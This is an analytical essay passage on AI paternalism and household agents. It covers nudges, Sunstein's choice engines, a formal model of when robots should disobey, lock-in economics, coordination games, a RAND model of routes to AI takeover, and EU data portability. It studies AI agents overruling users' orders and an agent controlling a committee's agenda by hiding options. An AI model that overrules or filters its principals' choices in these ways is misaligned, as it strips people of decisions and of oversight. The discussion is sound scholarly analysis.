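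Dworkin considers a limited test that works well here. A hidden influence restricts someone's autonomy if she would reject it on learning of it, and it would then stop affecting her. For example, the system could tell Agnes that it lists the unsalted fish first because of her blood pressure. If she doesn't mind and leaves the list alone, little was wrong with it, but if she scrolls straight to the bottom from then on, the list had relied on her ignorance. Telling people about a default may weaken its influence less than designers fear. In a study of end-of-life care that Dworkin cites, a default influenced people just as much after they learned that someone had chosen it for its usual effect.

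Ordinary opinion is a poor guide to which nudges are manipulative. Dworkin also cites experiments by Fox and Tannenbaum in which people on the political left supported nudges illustrated with liberal aims and opposed the same nudges when the aims were conservative, while people on the right did the reverse. Joel, who worries about his mother's blood pressure and doesn't share her liking for herring, will probably find the fish list helpful rather than manipulative.

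### Limits that people set for themselves

Carmen consented to her rule against raising the $200 pot before the month is over, much as Odysseus told his crew to tie him to the mast, so the rule doesn't meet Dworkin's second condition for paternalism, which is lack of consent. But on the 20th she tells the agent to release another $90 for Theo's school trip, and the agent has to choose which of her two instructions to obey.

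Mill thought that the law should not enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery, because the man would give up all his later choices in a single act. He also quoted Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that agreements involving personal services should bind people only for a limited time, though he found the matter more complicated than Humboldt did. On this reasoning, a spending limit that expires in ten days is much easier to defend than one that runs for five years.

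The limit's purpose also matters, because Carmen set it to guard against temptation and an unforeseen school trip isn't one. The soft paternalist's check would suit this case. The agent could remind her of the limit, wait a day and then do what she says. The wait would often be long enough for an impulse to fade, but she would still need the $90 for the trip. An agent that never gave way would hold Carmen to a decision she made without knowing about the trip, and one that always gave way at once would make the limit useless.

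Her consent doesn't cover Joel. If she capped the pot to stop him buying gadgets he later regrets, she is acting paternalistically towards him through the agent.

### Sunstein's case for choice engines

Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who once oversaw regulation at the White House, thinks AI could steer people's choices more gently and accurately. *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024) sketches the idea, and *Brave New World?* (2024; final version published in a law journal in 2025) gives the full argument. A *choice engine* is a tool, usually online, that uses information about a person and her preferences to recommend one option or a short list. A shopper might ask for a laptop that costs less than $1,200, weighs under three pounds and runs for eight hours.

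His starting point is that most measures treat everyone alike, although people differ. Calorie labels seem to have less effect on people with self-control problems, who most need the help, than on everyone else. Some households would pay to stop receiving reports on their energy use. In one large sample, the average person would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing graphic warnings on sugary drinks. A label can therefore improve the average diet and still do harm, if it changes the meals of people who already ate well and makes the rest feel ashamed. A choice engine could warn only the people a warning would help.

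Sunstein wants these tools to correct missing information and *behavioural biases*, which are predictable errors of judgement. He focuses on *present bias*, the habit of giving far too little weight to the future. He calls a cost that people impose on their future selves an *internality*. In a study he quotes, car buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs as worth only 16 to 39 cents when they made their purchase. A car that saved them $1,000 in fuel would seem worth only $160 to $390 extra. One of these tools could show the full saving and mark the car "Best For You", and the buyer could still choose another.

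Sunstein himself stresses that how often people make such errors is an empirical question. Other studies find that car buyers respond readily to changes in petrol prices, and that more information about fuel economy doesn't change what they buy. If buyers already understand the cost of fuel and care more about legroom, the choice engine has no error to correct.

A choice engine that just lists suitable options isn't paternalistic. Sunstein calls one moderately paternalistic if it puts real obstacles in a buyer's way, such as warnings, "are you sure" questions or several extra clicks. A highly paternalistic engine forbids some options or makes them extremely hard to choose. He would normally leave every option open, but he calls freedom of choice "only a presumption", which large internalities and clear evidence of bias could overcome. Keeping every option open, which makes his proposal attractive,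 is therefore a policy that a legislature could change if estimates of internalities or bias changed.

In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) connects the proposal to Mill and Hayek, who both defended free choice partly because they thought people know most about their own situations. He argues that an engine that adapts to each person could respect their autonomy and dignity while correcting their errors.

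Sunstein concedes that an engine given only someone's age and income will be as crude as a label. He also concedes that language models show some human biases and may have others that nobody has named, and that designers may simply want the customer's money. When he asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car, it listed ten techniques, including false urgency and a decoy model that makes the expensive car look like good value. He wants consumer law to cover these tools, with limits on hidden fees and on options that are clearly worse than others on offer. *Liberal AI* adds that illiberal AI already exists.

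Most of his examples end with a recommendation, but the family's agent also makes the purchase. His closest parallel is retirement saving, where employers enrol workers in a plan they can leave. This works largely because workers stay in the plan they were put in. With the same inertia that leaves a thermostat at its preset temperature, a bad basket would keep arriving as reliably as a good one. Agnes loses nothing by ignoring a recommendation, but if she ignores a standing order that omits herring, she goes without it.

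### When having to choose is the imposition

Sunstein (2017) argues in *Forcing People To Choose Is Paternalistic* that making people decide everything themselves, a possible safeguard against paternalism, can also override their wishes. A taxi passenger may want the driver to pick the route, for example, and asking her to choose takes a little of her attention. People may prefer not to choose because they are busy, afraid of a mistake, short of information or unwilling to take the blame. Sunstein argues that an institution that makes them choose anyway, because it believes practice at choosing will do them good, is substituting its judgement for theirs.

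Meta's rule that Muse users must approve every purchase may be paternalistic. Suppose a user wants to waive the rule for milk and Meta refuses. If Meta refuses for her own protection, the rule is paternalistic in Dworkin's sense. If it refuses because it doesn't want to be held responsible for mistaken orders, the rule is just a business decision.

In *Requiring choice is a form of paternalism*, Sunstein favours "simplified active choosing" in many settings. Under this approach, an institution asks people what they want and applies a default to those who would rather not answer. He grants that required choice may be justified where it places little burden on people, adds no errors and helps them to learn or to form their own preferences.

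People who don't want to make a choice haven't consented to whatever is chosen for them. The passenger left the route to the driver, but she would object if he went past his cousin's shop to collect a parcel. The agent also can't infer what Agnes wants from Joel's wish to stop thinking about groceries.

### McCord's reply

Brendan McCord answered *Liberal AI* in the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* (2026). He imagines an engine that works just as Sunstein hopes. It detects that a woman eats sensibly all day but loses control at ten at night, intervenes only when she needs help, and leaves all her options open. Its success worries him. Sunstein had remarked that the words of *On Liberty* are about knowledge while its music is romantic. McCord accuses him of then using only the words and leaving out the music, which he takes to be Mill's practice argument.

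A woman who consults an AI system once, about a car, loses nothing important. If she consults it about every significant decision for ten years, she still has all her options but loses much of her ability to weigh them. She can opt out, but she would then be deciding with a beginner's judgement. McCord calls this process a ratchet. The more the system outperforms her, the more sensible it is for her to defer to it, but deferring gives her less practice, so the system's lead grows. If the provider later starts to exploit her, she is badly placed to notice.

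McCord distinguishes *agency*, the ability to get what you want, from *autonomy*, which he defines strictly as self-rule. A person rules herself when she sets the standards by which she judges her options. A good engine can increase her agency while reducing her autonomy. McCord thinks Sunstein's two tests, whether outcomes improve and whether options remain open, would detect only the increase in agency.

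He also asks who decides what counts as a bias. Sunstein's engine steers people towards what they would choose if they had enough information and no biases. McCord says the engine must be the one to describe that ideal chooser. The engine then compares the woman's real choices with its own model of her. As she follows its advice, her tastes move towards the model, until what she wants matches what it recommends. She feels that she is becoming more reasonable, but she cannot tell whether she is only becoming more like the model.

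McCord thinks Hayek has been treated the same way as Mill. Sunstein regards local knowledge as information that an AI might gather better than a central planner could. McCord answers that much of this knowledge doesn't exist until people act, live with the results and adjust. Carmen, for example, might learn that Theo no longer likes meat only because she asked him what he wanted for dinner. McCord quotes Hayek's complaint that coercion eliminates a person as a "thinking and valuing" being, and argues that a system could do the same without coercion, by doing the thinking and valuing for her. *Freedom, Experiments of Living, and the Knowledge Problem*, a review of Sunstein's book *On Liberalism*, finds a similar tension between Sunstein's behavioural economics and his respect for Hayek.

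McCord borrows Tocqueville's description, in *Democracy in America*, of a power that is "absolute, detailed, regular, far-seeing, and mild". This power would resemble a parent's if it prepared people for adulthood, but it tries to keep them children.

### Where the reply needs evidence

McCord predicts that judgement weakens when people delegate decisions, but supports this with only a few studies of students and programmers. Those studies concern skill at a task, which is different from the ability to decide what matters. Mill offers only a comparison with muscles, and Sunstein could answer that attention is limited. If Carmen stops comparing detergents, she might spend the hour thinking about whether Agnes can still manage the stairs. Delegation would then exercise her judgement more than before, but McCord has the better case if she spends the hour scrolling on her phone. Settling the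 question would require records of what people do with the time they save.

The prediction is most plausible for Theo. Carmen and Joel managed a household before they had an agent, so they have a skill they could lose, but he may never acquire it. He is also the one everyone in the family feels entitled to overrule, although he has the most to gain from practice in small choices. The practice argument seems almost irrelevant to Agnes, who is 82. If it is wrong to overrule her choice of herring, that is because the supper is hers, not because choosing it builds her character.

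McCord's objection about bias is the stronger part of his reply, and it doesn't depend on anyone losing a skill. But he overstates it when he says the standard must come from the engine. Sunstein describes engines that ask people what they care about and show the ranking with and without a given factor. Some mistakes are also mistakes by anyone's standard, as when Joel pays $12 a month for a service he has forgotten.

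Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, distinguishes a standard found within a person's own outlook, which includes what her ideal self would think, from one wholly outside it. The forgotten subscription is a mistake by Joel's own standard. The herring is much less clearly a mistake. Sunstein accepts that people may reasonably give the future somewhat less weight because they might not live to see it. An 82-year-old has more reason to do so than most, so her choice may be sensible even if it would look like present bias in a forty-year-old.

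Hayek's point also applies more to some decisions than to others. Software can schedule a heat pump around electricity prices without any knowledge that comes from the experience of choosing, but picking a birthday present requires that knowledge. Tocqueville was describing one power over a whole people, so the comparison with him is weak for an agent that Carmen can cancel tonight and stronger where leaving is hard, as with county care.

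McCord must also answer Sunstein's point about forced choice. If practice at choosing is valuable, the obvious remedy is to make people choose more often than they want to, which is itself paternalistic. He could reply that people can ask for practice. Carmen could tell her agent to leave Sunday's menu to her, or to hold back its ranking until she has made her own. Probably few people would do this, because most of them got an agent to avoid the trouble of choosing.

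### A formal model of obedience

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, give part of this dispute a mathematical form. A person orders a robot, by which they mean any autonomous system, to take some action, and the robot may obey or do something else. Both want what is good for the person, but only the person knows what that is. Each option has features, such as price or saltiness, and its value to her is a weighted sum:

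value = θ₁ × (feature 1) + θ₂ × (feature 2) + …

The weights θ express how much she cares about each feature, and the robot has to infer them from her orders. She also makes mistakes. The probability that she orders a given option is proportional to exp(value/β), so she is more likely to order better options. She almost always orders the best option when β is close to zero, and orders almost at random when β is very large.

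Milli and colleagues compare a robot that always obeys a person with one that estimates her preference weights from all her orders so far and picks the option with the highest estimated value. They call the expected extra value from the estimating robot its *autonomy advantage*. They prove that if the robot models her correctly and makes the best use of the evidence, this advantage is never negative, and blind obedience is best only for a person who never errs. This is because the estimating robot can always obey, and departs from an order only when it expects to do better. The advantage eventually becomes larger for a more erratic person, although the robot takes longer to learn from her because each order reveals less. In the long run, the robot obeys only when her order is the best one available.

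All of this depends on a correct model. Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose models included too many or too few features. Robots with extra features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than robots that always obeyed. Robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could leave the person worse off than if they had always obeyed.

One of their small examples can be restated with fish. Suppose the agent records only salt and price. Anchovies are highest on both, cod is lowest on both, and herring is halfway between them. Whatever weights the agent tries, either anchovies or cod will score at least as well as herring. No weights can make herring the clear favourite, so Agnes's request for herring looks like an error. She wants it because her sister used to pickle it, but the agent doesn't record that. This is close to McCord's objection about bias. Whoever chooses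 the features decides which reasons the agent can recognise, and it will treat the others as mistakes.

Milli and colleagues recommend a richer list of features than seems necessary. They also favour *maximum likelihood* estimation, which picks the weights that make the person's orders most probable. After a single order, these weights nearly always imply that the person wanted what she asked for, so they can be used to test for missing features. The robot obeys for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks whether the weights estimated from each order alone would have supported that order. If they often would not, the list is probably incomplete, and the robot should go on obeying. They advise aiming in the long run for robots that judge when to obey, and erring on the side of obedience until then.

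The proofs leave out much of what worries Sunstein and McCord. They assume that the robot has no interests of its own, such as earning commission from a shop. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, drops that assumption and treats the gap between what a delegate pursues and what is good for its principal as a loss in itself. The proofs also assume that the person's weights stay fixed, so she cannot drift towards the robot's model of her, and that she makes errors at the same rate however long the robot has been deciding for her.

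### An illustration with a thousand choices

An invented example illustrates how much depends on the agent's accuracy for a particular person. Joel and Agnes each make 1,000 choices between two options, one of which is better for them. Each errs in 10% of the choices. The agent errs in 5% of Joel's choices and, because it models Agnes poorly, in 25% of hers. Its errors are independent of theirs. Since there are only two options, either the agent or the person must be right whenever they disagree.

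| | Joel | Agnes |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes if the agent always obeys | 100 | 100 |
| Disagreements | 140 | 300 |
| Mistakes that the agent would correct | 95 | 75 |
| Mistakes that the agent would introduce | 45 | 225 |
| Mistakes if the agent overrules every disagreement | 50 | 250 |

Overruling Joel halves his mistakes, but he was right in 45 of the 140 cases in which the agent overruled him, and those are probably the ones he will remember. Overruling Agnes would lead to two and a half times as many mistakes as before.

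If Carmen and Theo err as often as Joel does, and the agent is as accurate for them as it is for him, the family's total is 400 mistakes whether or not the agent overrules people. With overruling, Joel, Carmen and Theo each bear 50 mistakes and Agnes bears 250. A provider that checked only the household total would find no change, although well over half of the mistakes now fall on Agnes.

The agent could warn instead of overruling. Suppose Joel accepts 60 of the 95 good warnings and 10 of the 45 bad ones. He then makes 50 mistakes, as few as if the agent overruled him, and he still makes every decision. But this works only if he can tell good warnings from bad ones, and McCord expects him to lose that ability. If Agnes accepts every warning, she ends up with 250 mistakes, the same number as if she had no say.

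These counts give the wrong detergent the same weight as a missed pill. They also depend on each choice having a better option that someone could identify, which is the point in dispute over the herring. They give no weight to deciding for oneself.

The calculation can include a price for being overruled. If each mistake costs Joel $4, overruling saves him $200 over the thousand choices. But if he would pay more than about $1.43 to avoid each of the 140 overrulings, he is worse off with the more accurate agent. Perrier proposes something similar for welfare economics, where a person's welfare would depend on her rights and the conditions of her choices as well as the goods she receives. A Kantian would refuse to make this calculation. On that view, as Dworkin explains it, taking a decision away from a competent adult treats her as a mere means to her own good, however mistaken her choice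 might have been.

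## Models of dependence and lock-in

In some models, unlike in the proofs by Milli and colleagues, using a system can change the person, her neighbours or the market. These models can explain why a family might keep an agent it no longer prefers. Each isolates one cause, though a real family would usually face several at once.

### Switching costs that grow

Suppose the family's agent learns things every month that would cost $15 to teach a new one, such as which pharmacy delivers on a bank holiday or how Theo's training changes Wednesday's dinner. A rival agent would be worth $10 a month more to them. The family looks 24 months ahead, so it values the better service at 24 × $10 = $240. After t months, rebuilding the memory and routines costs 15t dollars, and switching pays only if

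15t < 240, or t < 16.

In month 15, Carmen should still switch. In month 16 the gain and the cost are equal, and after that the family does better to keep the worse agent, though nothing warns them of the change. If a data transfer halves the rebuilding cost, the condition becomes 7.5t < 240, and switching is worthwhile until month 32.

The same arithmetic shows how badly a provider can treat a settled customer before losing them. After one year, the rebuilding cost is $180, or $7.50 a month over the next 24 months, so the family will keep an agent that is up to $7.50 a month worse than its rival. After four years, they will tolerate a difference of up to $30 a month. A provider that expects this can afford to give the agent away at first, which may be why Carmen's came free with her phone.

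These results depend on how far ahead the family looks and how quickly the agent's knowledge becomes outdated. A family that looks only six months ahead expects to gain $60 from switching, so it is locked in from month 4. If a tenth of the agent's knowledge becomes useless every month, the rebuilding cost never rises above $150, because at that level each month's $15 of new learning only replaces what has expired, and switching is always worthwhile. Some knowledge lasts longer than the rest. The agent must relearn Theo's timetable every September, but its knowledge that Agnes dislikes mince will probably stay useful.

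A data transfer helps much less if the family wants to go back to a list on the fridge.

### How early chance can settle the matter

Switching costs lock in each family separately, but a product can lock in many families at once if it becomes more useful as more people adopt it. The economist Brian Arthur studied such products in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) gives three reasons for the effect. Makers and users learn, large producers have lower costs, and each user benefits when others use the same product. Under these conditions, an inferior product that everybody uses can be a better choice than a superior one with no users.

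Arthur's basic model has two technologies and two kinds of buyer, who arrive in random order. Each kind prefers a different technology, but both also care how many people have already adopted each one. Thirty homes that share a battery could face this choice between two energy agents, A and B. Half of the homes prefer A's design and half prefer B's, in each case by $7 a month. A home also gains $2 a month for each neighbour on the same system, because their agents can trade charging slots.

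At first every home picks the system it likes. Once A is four homes ahead, its lead is worth $8 a month, which outweighs the $7, so even homes that prefer B pick A and the lead keeps growing. If the two kinds of home are equally likely to come next, one system gets four homes ahead after 16 choices on average, and in nearly nine cases in ten this happens before all thirty have chosen. A and B are equally likely to win. Someone who knew every household's tastes still couldn't predict the winner without knowing the order in which they chose.

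Suppose all thirty homes end up on A, and a new system appears that is worth $20 a month more to each of them. The first home to move would gain $20 but lose its links with 29 neighbours, worth $58, so no home moves alone. If they all moved on the same day, each would gain $20.

Economists disagree about whether this trap has occurred in practice. Paul David argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) that early accidents fixed the layout of the typewriter keyboard and that typists kept it although the later Dvorak layout was faster. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for Dvorak was poor. August Dvorak, who held the patent on the keyboard, seems to have been involved in the US Navy study that favoured it, and a 1956 study for the US government found no advantage in retraining typists.

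Liebowitz and Margolis's *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (1995) distinguishes three kinds of path dependence. An early accident may have a lasting effect that harms nobody, like the side of the road a country drives on. People may regret a choice that was sensible given what they knew. Or they may stay with an inferior system even though they know of a better one and could feasibly switch. Liebowitz and Margolis think only the third is inefficient, and they doubt that it is common, because anyone who could profit from the switch has a reason to organise it.

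Their argument applies to the battery example. Once ten homes have moved to the new system, every remaining home gains by following, so the seller could pay the first ten to switch, starting at $38 a month for the first and falling to $2 for the tenth. The residents could also meet and vote. Neither remedy works as easily for a million strangers who use the same shopping agent, but the keyboard dispute is a reason not to assume that the popular system is the worse one.

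### Pressure from other households

Neighbours who adopt an agent can also make things harder for a household that doesn't. *The Prices of Autonomy in Resource Division*, a 2026 preprint, measures this with tournaments in which simulated players, some of them following AI advice, divide scarce resources. The games include the Lifeboat Problem and the Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem.

The second game takes its name from cheap, fixed-price restaurants that labourers in Kolkata once used. *The Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem and Resource Utilization* (2007) introduced a version in which there are as many restaurants as customers, and the customers all rank them the same way and choose at the same moment. Each restaurant feeds one person. Anyone turned away goes without dinner, because walking to another restaurant would make them late for work. A coordinator could feed everybody by sending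 each person to a different restaurant, then move them all one place along the ranking the next evening. Without a coordinator, the best strategy in *Statistics of the Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem* (2010) filled about 80% of the restaurants.

*MAD Chairs* (Santos-Lang and Homan, 2025), a preprint, recommends taking turns in a game where players outnumber the resources and two players who pick the same one both lose. Players keep accounts of who owes favours to whom, and those who have gone without get priority. For example, five homes might share four car-charging sockets that cut out if two cars use the same one. Each night, the three homes that are owed the most get a socket each, and the other two collide on the fourth. Winning adds to a home's debts, so the order keeps changing, and each home charges on 60% of nights. If one of the last two stands aside each night, four homes can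 charge and the figure rises to 80%.

Santos-Lang and Homan contrast this with a *caste* strategy, in which the homes that have won most keep their sockets and the same two always lose. They prove that if these are the only two strategies, and homes switch whenever it improves their long-run results, everyone ends up effectively taking turns. The lowest home in the caste has nothing to lose by switching, and once it does, the same is true of the next home up.

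Other strategies can do better at someone's expense. Four homes with encrypted agents could secretly reshuffle the four sockets among themselves every night. The fifth home would have to guess, so it would spoil one socket a night and never charge. Each coalition member would charge on 75% of nights, which beats 60% but falls short of the 80% available if everyone takes turns and stands aside when asked. With n homes and m sockets, coalition members charge on (2m − n)/m of nights. Taking turns gives every home m/n, which is larger whenever (n − m)² > 0. Coalition members therefore charge less often than they would on a fully cooperative street, though they may charge more often than on one that hasn't learned to stand aside.

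A simpler invented example shows how the preprint's four prices arise. Ten homes choose among ten charging slots, and if several pick the same slot, one of them, chosen at random, gets it. Homes with an agent follow a rota that gives each a different slot, while homes without an agent guess.

| Other homes with an agent | Nights in 100 that a guessing home charges | Nights in 100 if it joins | Cost of guessing |
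|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 65 | 0 |
| 5 | 63 | 82 | 19 |
| 9 | 55 | 100 | 45 |

If nobody has an agent, each home charges on 65 nights in 100, although all ten could charge every night. The missing 35 nights are the *benefit of advice*, which people give up by delaying or banning AI. In the preprint, this loss falls mostly on those who repeatedly get less. The *collateral damage* is the drop from 65 nights to 55 for a home that never changes its habits, caused by its neighbours changing theirs. The last column shows the *price of your own autonomy*, which starts at zero and climbs as others join. The preprint reports exponential growth in its own games. When nine homes follow the rota and one guesses, each of the nine loses about five nights in 100 to collisions with the tenth. The nine would gain by forcing it to join, and the preprint calls this incentive the *price of others' autonomy*.

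The last harm is the most troubling, because it gives satisfied users a reason to take away other people's choice. But most of these harms come from failing to coordinate, and coordination doesn't always need AI. Ten homes could pin a paper rota to a noticeboard. The preprint's case for AI is that people can't keep track of favours across a whole population, which is plausible for a city but much less so for a street. The games also treat every slot or seat as something to win, so they leave out the benefit to a home that guesses because it hates schedules.

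There is little evidence from human participants. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a bargaining experiment with 243 participants in groups that could use AI, found that those who turned down an AI delegate earned slightly more than people in groups without any AI. The difference fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Those who declined an AI adviser earned slightly less, which could easily be chance. Because participants chose whether to decline, neither result isolates the effect of other group members' AI, but there was no clear sign that it harmed those who declined.

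Delegation can also reduce checking that benefits neighbours as well as the person who does it. Hila describes a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each person does better by trusting the AI without checking it, but everyone does worse when all do so. Say that Carmen and her neighbour can each check half of their shared electricity bill, and that checking half takes $12 worth of time and saves each of them $10. Neither will bother, because whoever checks loses $2 by doing so, but if both checked, each would be $8 better off. Hila's remedy is communication and firm norms, such as an agreement to check in alternate months. He also thinks such patterns can reverse, for instance after a run of bad errors destroys users' trust.

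*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) makes a similar argument about the ability to handle unfamiliar problems. People deciding how much AI help to use weigh its convenience against the skill they expect to lose, but they give little weight to the loss to others. Suppose that delegating *a* hours of planning a week is worth 20*a* − *a*² dollars to Carmen's family, and that each hour erodes know-how worth $4 to the family and $8 to the rest of the street. The family delegates eight hours, the point at which another hour is worth only $4 to them. The best amount for the whole street is four hours, where another hour is worth the full $12.

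*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a model in which good decisions require both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own circumstances. People add to the shared knowledge as they learn for themselves, but an AI agent that gives accurate personal advice leaves them less reason to make that effort. According to the MIT Stone Center, a moderately accurate agent can leave people better off, while a very accurate one leaves them worse off, and there is a critical level of shared knowledge that a community must stay above. These models assume that delegation weakens learning and don't measure the effect.

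### When people and agents learn from each other

An agent infers people's preferences from their actions, and people get some of their ideas about what to do from the agent. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study this loop between chatbots and their users in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. They use "lock-in" to mean that a set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent, which can happen even if the software is easy to leave.

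In one mathematical model, a group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each person makes noisy measurements and combines them with the AI's estimate, while the AI combines everybody's estimates. Neither the people nor the AI correct for the influence they have already had on each other, so they count the same evidence repeatedly and give it more weight each time. For example, if Agnes orders cod twice because the shop is out of herring, her shopping agent records that she likes cod and recommends it. She takes the recommendation as a sign that cod suits her and orders it again, which the agent treats as further evidence that she likes it.

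Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means as much weight as to one's own. With N participants, counting the AI, the estimates converge on the truth if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ ≤ 1.

Above 1, they almost certainly don't. In simulations at 1.1, every run settled on a false value.

For one person with a private agent, lock-in requires the product of the two trust weights to exceed 1, so at least one of them must trust the other more than itself. When four people share an agent, lock-in occurs if both weights are just over a half, and with a hundred people, just over a tenth is enough. A shared agent is therefore more prone to lock-in than a private one, unless people trust it less as the group grows, which Qiu and colleagues think often happens.

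The researchers then replaced the numbers with opinions. They gave 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, views from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, including whether a falling population is good for the young. Another copy acted as an authority, reading everyone's views and broadcasting a combined one. After repeated consultations, the group ended near one extreme or the other on all four topics. On one topic, a divided population became a tight cluster after 200 rounds. But these simulated people got no new evidence about the world between rounds, whereas Agnes gets some about cod every time she eats it.

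Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over a year. They extracted the concepts in people's messages, arranged them in a tree, and measured how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be in the tree. A low score means people are writing about similar things. They focused on morality, politics and religion.

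The diversity of what users typed fell over time with GPT-4 but rose with GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three dates on which a new model version replaced an old one, which fits the idea that retraining on users' data strengthens the feedback loop. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six versions of the analysis found lower diversity after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The researchers say they don't know why the drops occurred. Less variety in what people type also doesn't necessarily mean that their beliefs have become fixed, and it is even weaker evidence that their grocery orders would.

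In a household, the agent can partly correct the loop with little effort. It could give less weight to choices that it steered or that a shortage forced, and it could occasionally offer Agnes herring to see whether she takes it.

### Who can still decide: a residents' committee

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) ask which groups of people can still settle a matter. They call a group a *decisive coalition* if it can get its way whatever the others want. A *minimal* coalition would lose this power if any member left. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who is in them.

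Imagine a committee of five residents that decides by majority vote. Any three can carry a motion, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all of them human. Here is what two of RAND's three routes to lost control would do to it, followed by an extreme case:

| Who votes | Size of a minimal coalition | Number of minimal coalitions | Number without an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five residents | 3 | 10 | 10 |
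| Three residents, after two give up their seats | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Three residents and two AI agents | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| One AI agent | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Losing two residents is *human disenfranchisement*. Fewer people decide, but those who remain are still in charge. Giving two seats to agents is *AI enfranchisement*. The three residents can then overrule the agents only if they all agree. Measuring only the size of coalitions would miss this change, because the minimal coalitions are as large and as numerous as before.

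The remaining route is *AI agenda control*. All five residents on the committee keep their votes, but an agent sorts eight bids for a new roof and shows them only three. Counting the votes would reveal nothing wrong, though no majority can choose any of the five bids the agent left out. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle route because people don't know what they haven't seen. A measure of the committee's power has to cover all eight bids, so someone has to keep a list of them.

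In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The last row of the table gives one example, but the coalition could also be an agent and the treasurer together, or the treasurer alone. If only Carmen can change the agent's instructions, her family is already close to this state, even though the coalition includes no AI.

Moon and Boudreaux treat the end state as irreversible, but the structure alone doesn't make it permanent, since a court or a new lease could restore the residents' votes. Boudreaux gives three further reasons why people might not recover control. The AI systems would have to hand power back, people might have lost the skill to use it, and removing systems from so many decisions would be expensive. All three reasons are much weaker for a committee than for a government.

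He also suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task the AI handles. These measures would help with a weakness of coalition counts, which give full credit to a resident who approves everything without reading it. A low override rate is ambiguous too, because people seldom overrule an agent that is usually right. The report recommends minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions and tests of whether an organisation could go back to human decision-making. A residents' committee could run such a test by choosing one contractor a year without the agent.

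### Could it last for generations?

Household arrangements usually end when the members die or move out and the next residents bring their own AI agent. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) list ageing and death, foreign intervention, and social or technological change among the things that have kept past institutions from lasting. They argue that AGI, roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can, could remove these limits. Digital storage could preserve a detailed statement of someone's aims without loss. AI systems could carry out those aims without successors who reinterpret them, and could guard against disruption. They argue that an institution could therefore remain stable for millions of years or more, but they don't conclude that this would be good.

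A small cut in the yearly risk that an arrangement breaks down can make it much more likely to last for decades. In a made-up example, an arrangement with an 8% chance of breaking down each year has about a 12% chance of lasting 25 years and about a one in 500 chance of lasting 75. If AI cuts the yearly risk to 1%, those chances rise to about 78% and 47%.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill says he thinks several developments could keep the effects of what people do now from fading over long periods. These include institutions enforced by AGI, a global concentration of power, beings that don't die, and the settlement of space. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he says he is not very confident that such events will occur.

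The washing-out view is much stronger for a family than for a civilisation. Carmen's instructions could easily be stored for a century, but they would stay in force only if the provider remained in business and kept obeying them, and if nobody in the family could cancel. Neither condition is easy to meet. Communities come closer to lasting lock-in. Property covenants already bind people who had no part in writing them, and a building's wiring can outlast several sets of tenants. An agent that enforced a founder's rules, and that no later vote could alter, would add to a problem that property law has dealt with for centuries.

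A milder inheritance is more likely. When Theo leaves home, he may take a copy of the family's agent, because starting with a blank one would mean losing routines worth hundreds of dollars to him. His children's agent may start from his. This would be path dependence without lock-in. Family recipes are passed down in a similar way, but the agent's copy doesn't fade, and nobody has to decide to pass it on.

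### What EU law lets people take with them

European Union law makes it easier to switch agents, but it helps people transfer their records more than what an agent has learned from them. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, people can obtain the personal data they gave one company in a common machine-readable format and pass it to another. The right applies to automated processing based on consent or a contract. European regulators interpret it to include data that a company observes, such as purchases or heating readings, but not the conclusions it draws from them. Agnes could therefore move her grocery orders to a new agent, but probably not the old agent's inference that she prefers fish on Fridays. She could ask to see that inference under a separate right of access.

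A shared memory complicates data transfers, because one person's transfer must not harm the rights of others. If Joel exports everything the family's agent has stored, he also exports his mother's medical notes.

The Digital Markets Act places stronger duties on the largest platforms, which must give users free, continuous and real-time access to data that users provide or generate. The Act can cover virtual assistants, but the duty applies only to services that the European Commission has designated, so an agent made by a very large company isn't automatically covered.

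The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers connected devices and cloud services. The owner of a smart thermostat can obtain its readings and have them sent to another company, though not to a platform that the Commission has designated under the Digital Markets Act. This right does not cover insights that the manufacturer derives with its own complex algorithms. A cloud contract can require at most two months' notice of a switch, and the switch should normally take no more than 30 days. Until 12 January 2027, providers may charge customers only the costs they incur for the switch, and after that they may charge nothing. Customers can take the input and output data generated by their use of the service, but not the provider's trade secrets.

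Those cloud rules cover software that people use over the internet, so a household agent may well qualify, although legislators wrote them mainly for business customers. They don't help CC's American users. A covered provider has to export the data and offer open interfaces, but it doesn't have to make the old routines work in a rival's product. The instructions Carmen typed and the orders that followed should be portable, but a pattern that exists only as an inference or inside a trained model probably isn't.

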